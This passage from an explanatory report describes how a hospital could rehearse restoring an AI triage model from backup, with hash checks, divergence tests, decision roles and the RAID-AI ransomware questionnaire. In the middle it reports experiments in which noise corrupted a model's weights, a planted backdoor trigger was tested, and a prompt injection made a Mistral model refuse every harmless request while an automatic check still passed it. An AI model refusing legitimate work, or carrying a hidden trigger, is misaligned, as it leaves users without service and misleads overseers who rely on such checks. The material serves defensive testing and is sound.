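The 30-hour estimate is a guess until somebody has restored the triage model from the offline copy. Rehearsing the restore shows whether the copy works, whether the inventory was complete and how long each step takes.

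The hospital should restore the model to an isolated machine that is not connected to live records. Staff check the model's hash against the one they recorded when they made the backup, load the model, and run it on a fixed set of test cases. They then compare its answers with those it gave when it was known to be working correctly, and a named person decides whether to return it to service. *Rethinking Ransomware Protection Targets for AI Systems* (Min and Kwak, 2026) proposes a similar procedure that automatically blocks the model if its accuracy is too low or its answers have shifted too far.

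Their experiments show why loading the file isn't a sufficient test. They added random noise to between 0.1% and 1% of the weights of TinyLlama, a small language model. The file still loaded normally, but the model's perplexity on five simple sentences rose by a factor of several hundred thousand. A hash check would also have caught this damage if the intruder couldn't change the recorded hash.

To measure a shift in answers, Min and Kwak use the Kullback–Leibler divergence in one of their tests:

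$$D = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often the healthy model gave answer $x$ and $Q(x)$ is how often the restored one does. Suppose the healthy triage model rated 20% of the test cases urgent, 50% soon and 30% routine, and the restored one rates 10%, 45% and 45% that way. Then $D \approx 0.07$, whereas identical shares would give zero. An exact copy on the same software should score zero or very nearly, so even 0.07 would need an explanation. A retrained model will always differ somewhat, so the hospital has to decide how large a $D$ to accept. The shares can also match when the model has swapped two patients' ratings, so a clinician should look at every case whose rating changed.

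Badly chosen test cases can let a faulty model pass. In another experiment, Min and Kwak added a prompt injection to requests sent to a 7-billion-weight Mistral model, and the model went from answering every harmless request to refusing all of them. Their automatic check still approved the model because it measured only how often the model refused requests it should refuse, and that had improved. A triage model that rated everyone urgent could likewise pass a test with few routine patients, so the hospital's test set needs plenty of them.

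A rehearsal also can't rule out a backdoor. Min and Kwak tested for one with a trigger they had planted themselves, which the hospital couldn't do.

The exercise should also settle who makes decisions. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample table of responsibilities, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an AI engineer does it, and the legal team gives advice. The table has no clinician, so the hospital should add one. The hospital could hold one of the rehearsals on a Saturday night, when the person with the key to the safe may be hard to reach.

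### Checking the plan with RAID-AI

The Ransomware Assessment and Incident Defense Framework for AI Systems (RAID-AI) is a free online questionnaire that could help the group find gaps. Behnaz Karimi of the consulting firm Accenture developed it over two years with Yuvaraj Govindarajulu, head of research at AIShield. They had already given a conference talk, *Emerging Frontiers Ransomware Attacks in AI Systems* (Karimi and Govindarajulu, 2025), on adapting ordinary ransomware defences to AI.

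In RAID-AI, which Poireault described in October 2026, users rate the maturity of each control from zero to five. Some controls are general, such as recovery, staff training and protection of sensitive data, while others concern the data, tools and running software of an AI system. The tool links the controls to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and CISA's performance goals, so a hospital that already reports against either can reuse some of that work. It also lets users match attacks to MITRE's two catalogues, ATT&CK for ordinary intrusions and ATLAS for AI, and to NIST's work on attacks against AI. It presents the results in dashboards for managers and a downloadable report of weaknesses.

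RAID-AI doesn't connect to the hospital's systems or ask for documents, so it is quick and safe to try but can't check the answers. A manager who knows that backups run every Sunday might give recovery a four, while the engineer who has never managed to restore one would give it a one. Karimi recommends filling it in at a workshop with managers, engineers and AI security specialists, which should bring out such disagreements. The group could add its own rule that no control scores above two without a dated test, so that the score for recovery would depend on the rehearsal.

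The hospital should also avoid judging itself by its average score. If it scores five on four controls and zero on offline copies, its average is 4.0, which looks excellent. RAID-AI concentrates on ransomware, so a good result would reveal little about the largest loss in the hospital's table, an assistant that discloses patient records to a stranger. The tool is more useful for checking the backup part of the plan than for setting priorities. Karimi hopes to build a similar tool for AI agents, which would be more relevant if the hospital later lets the assistant book appointments or change prescriptions.
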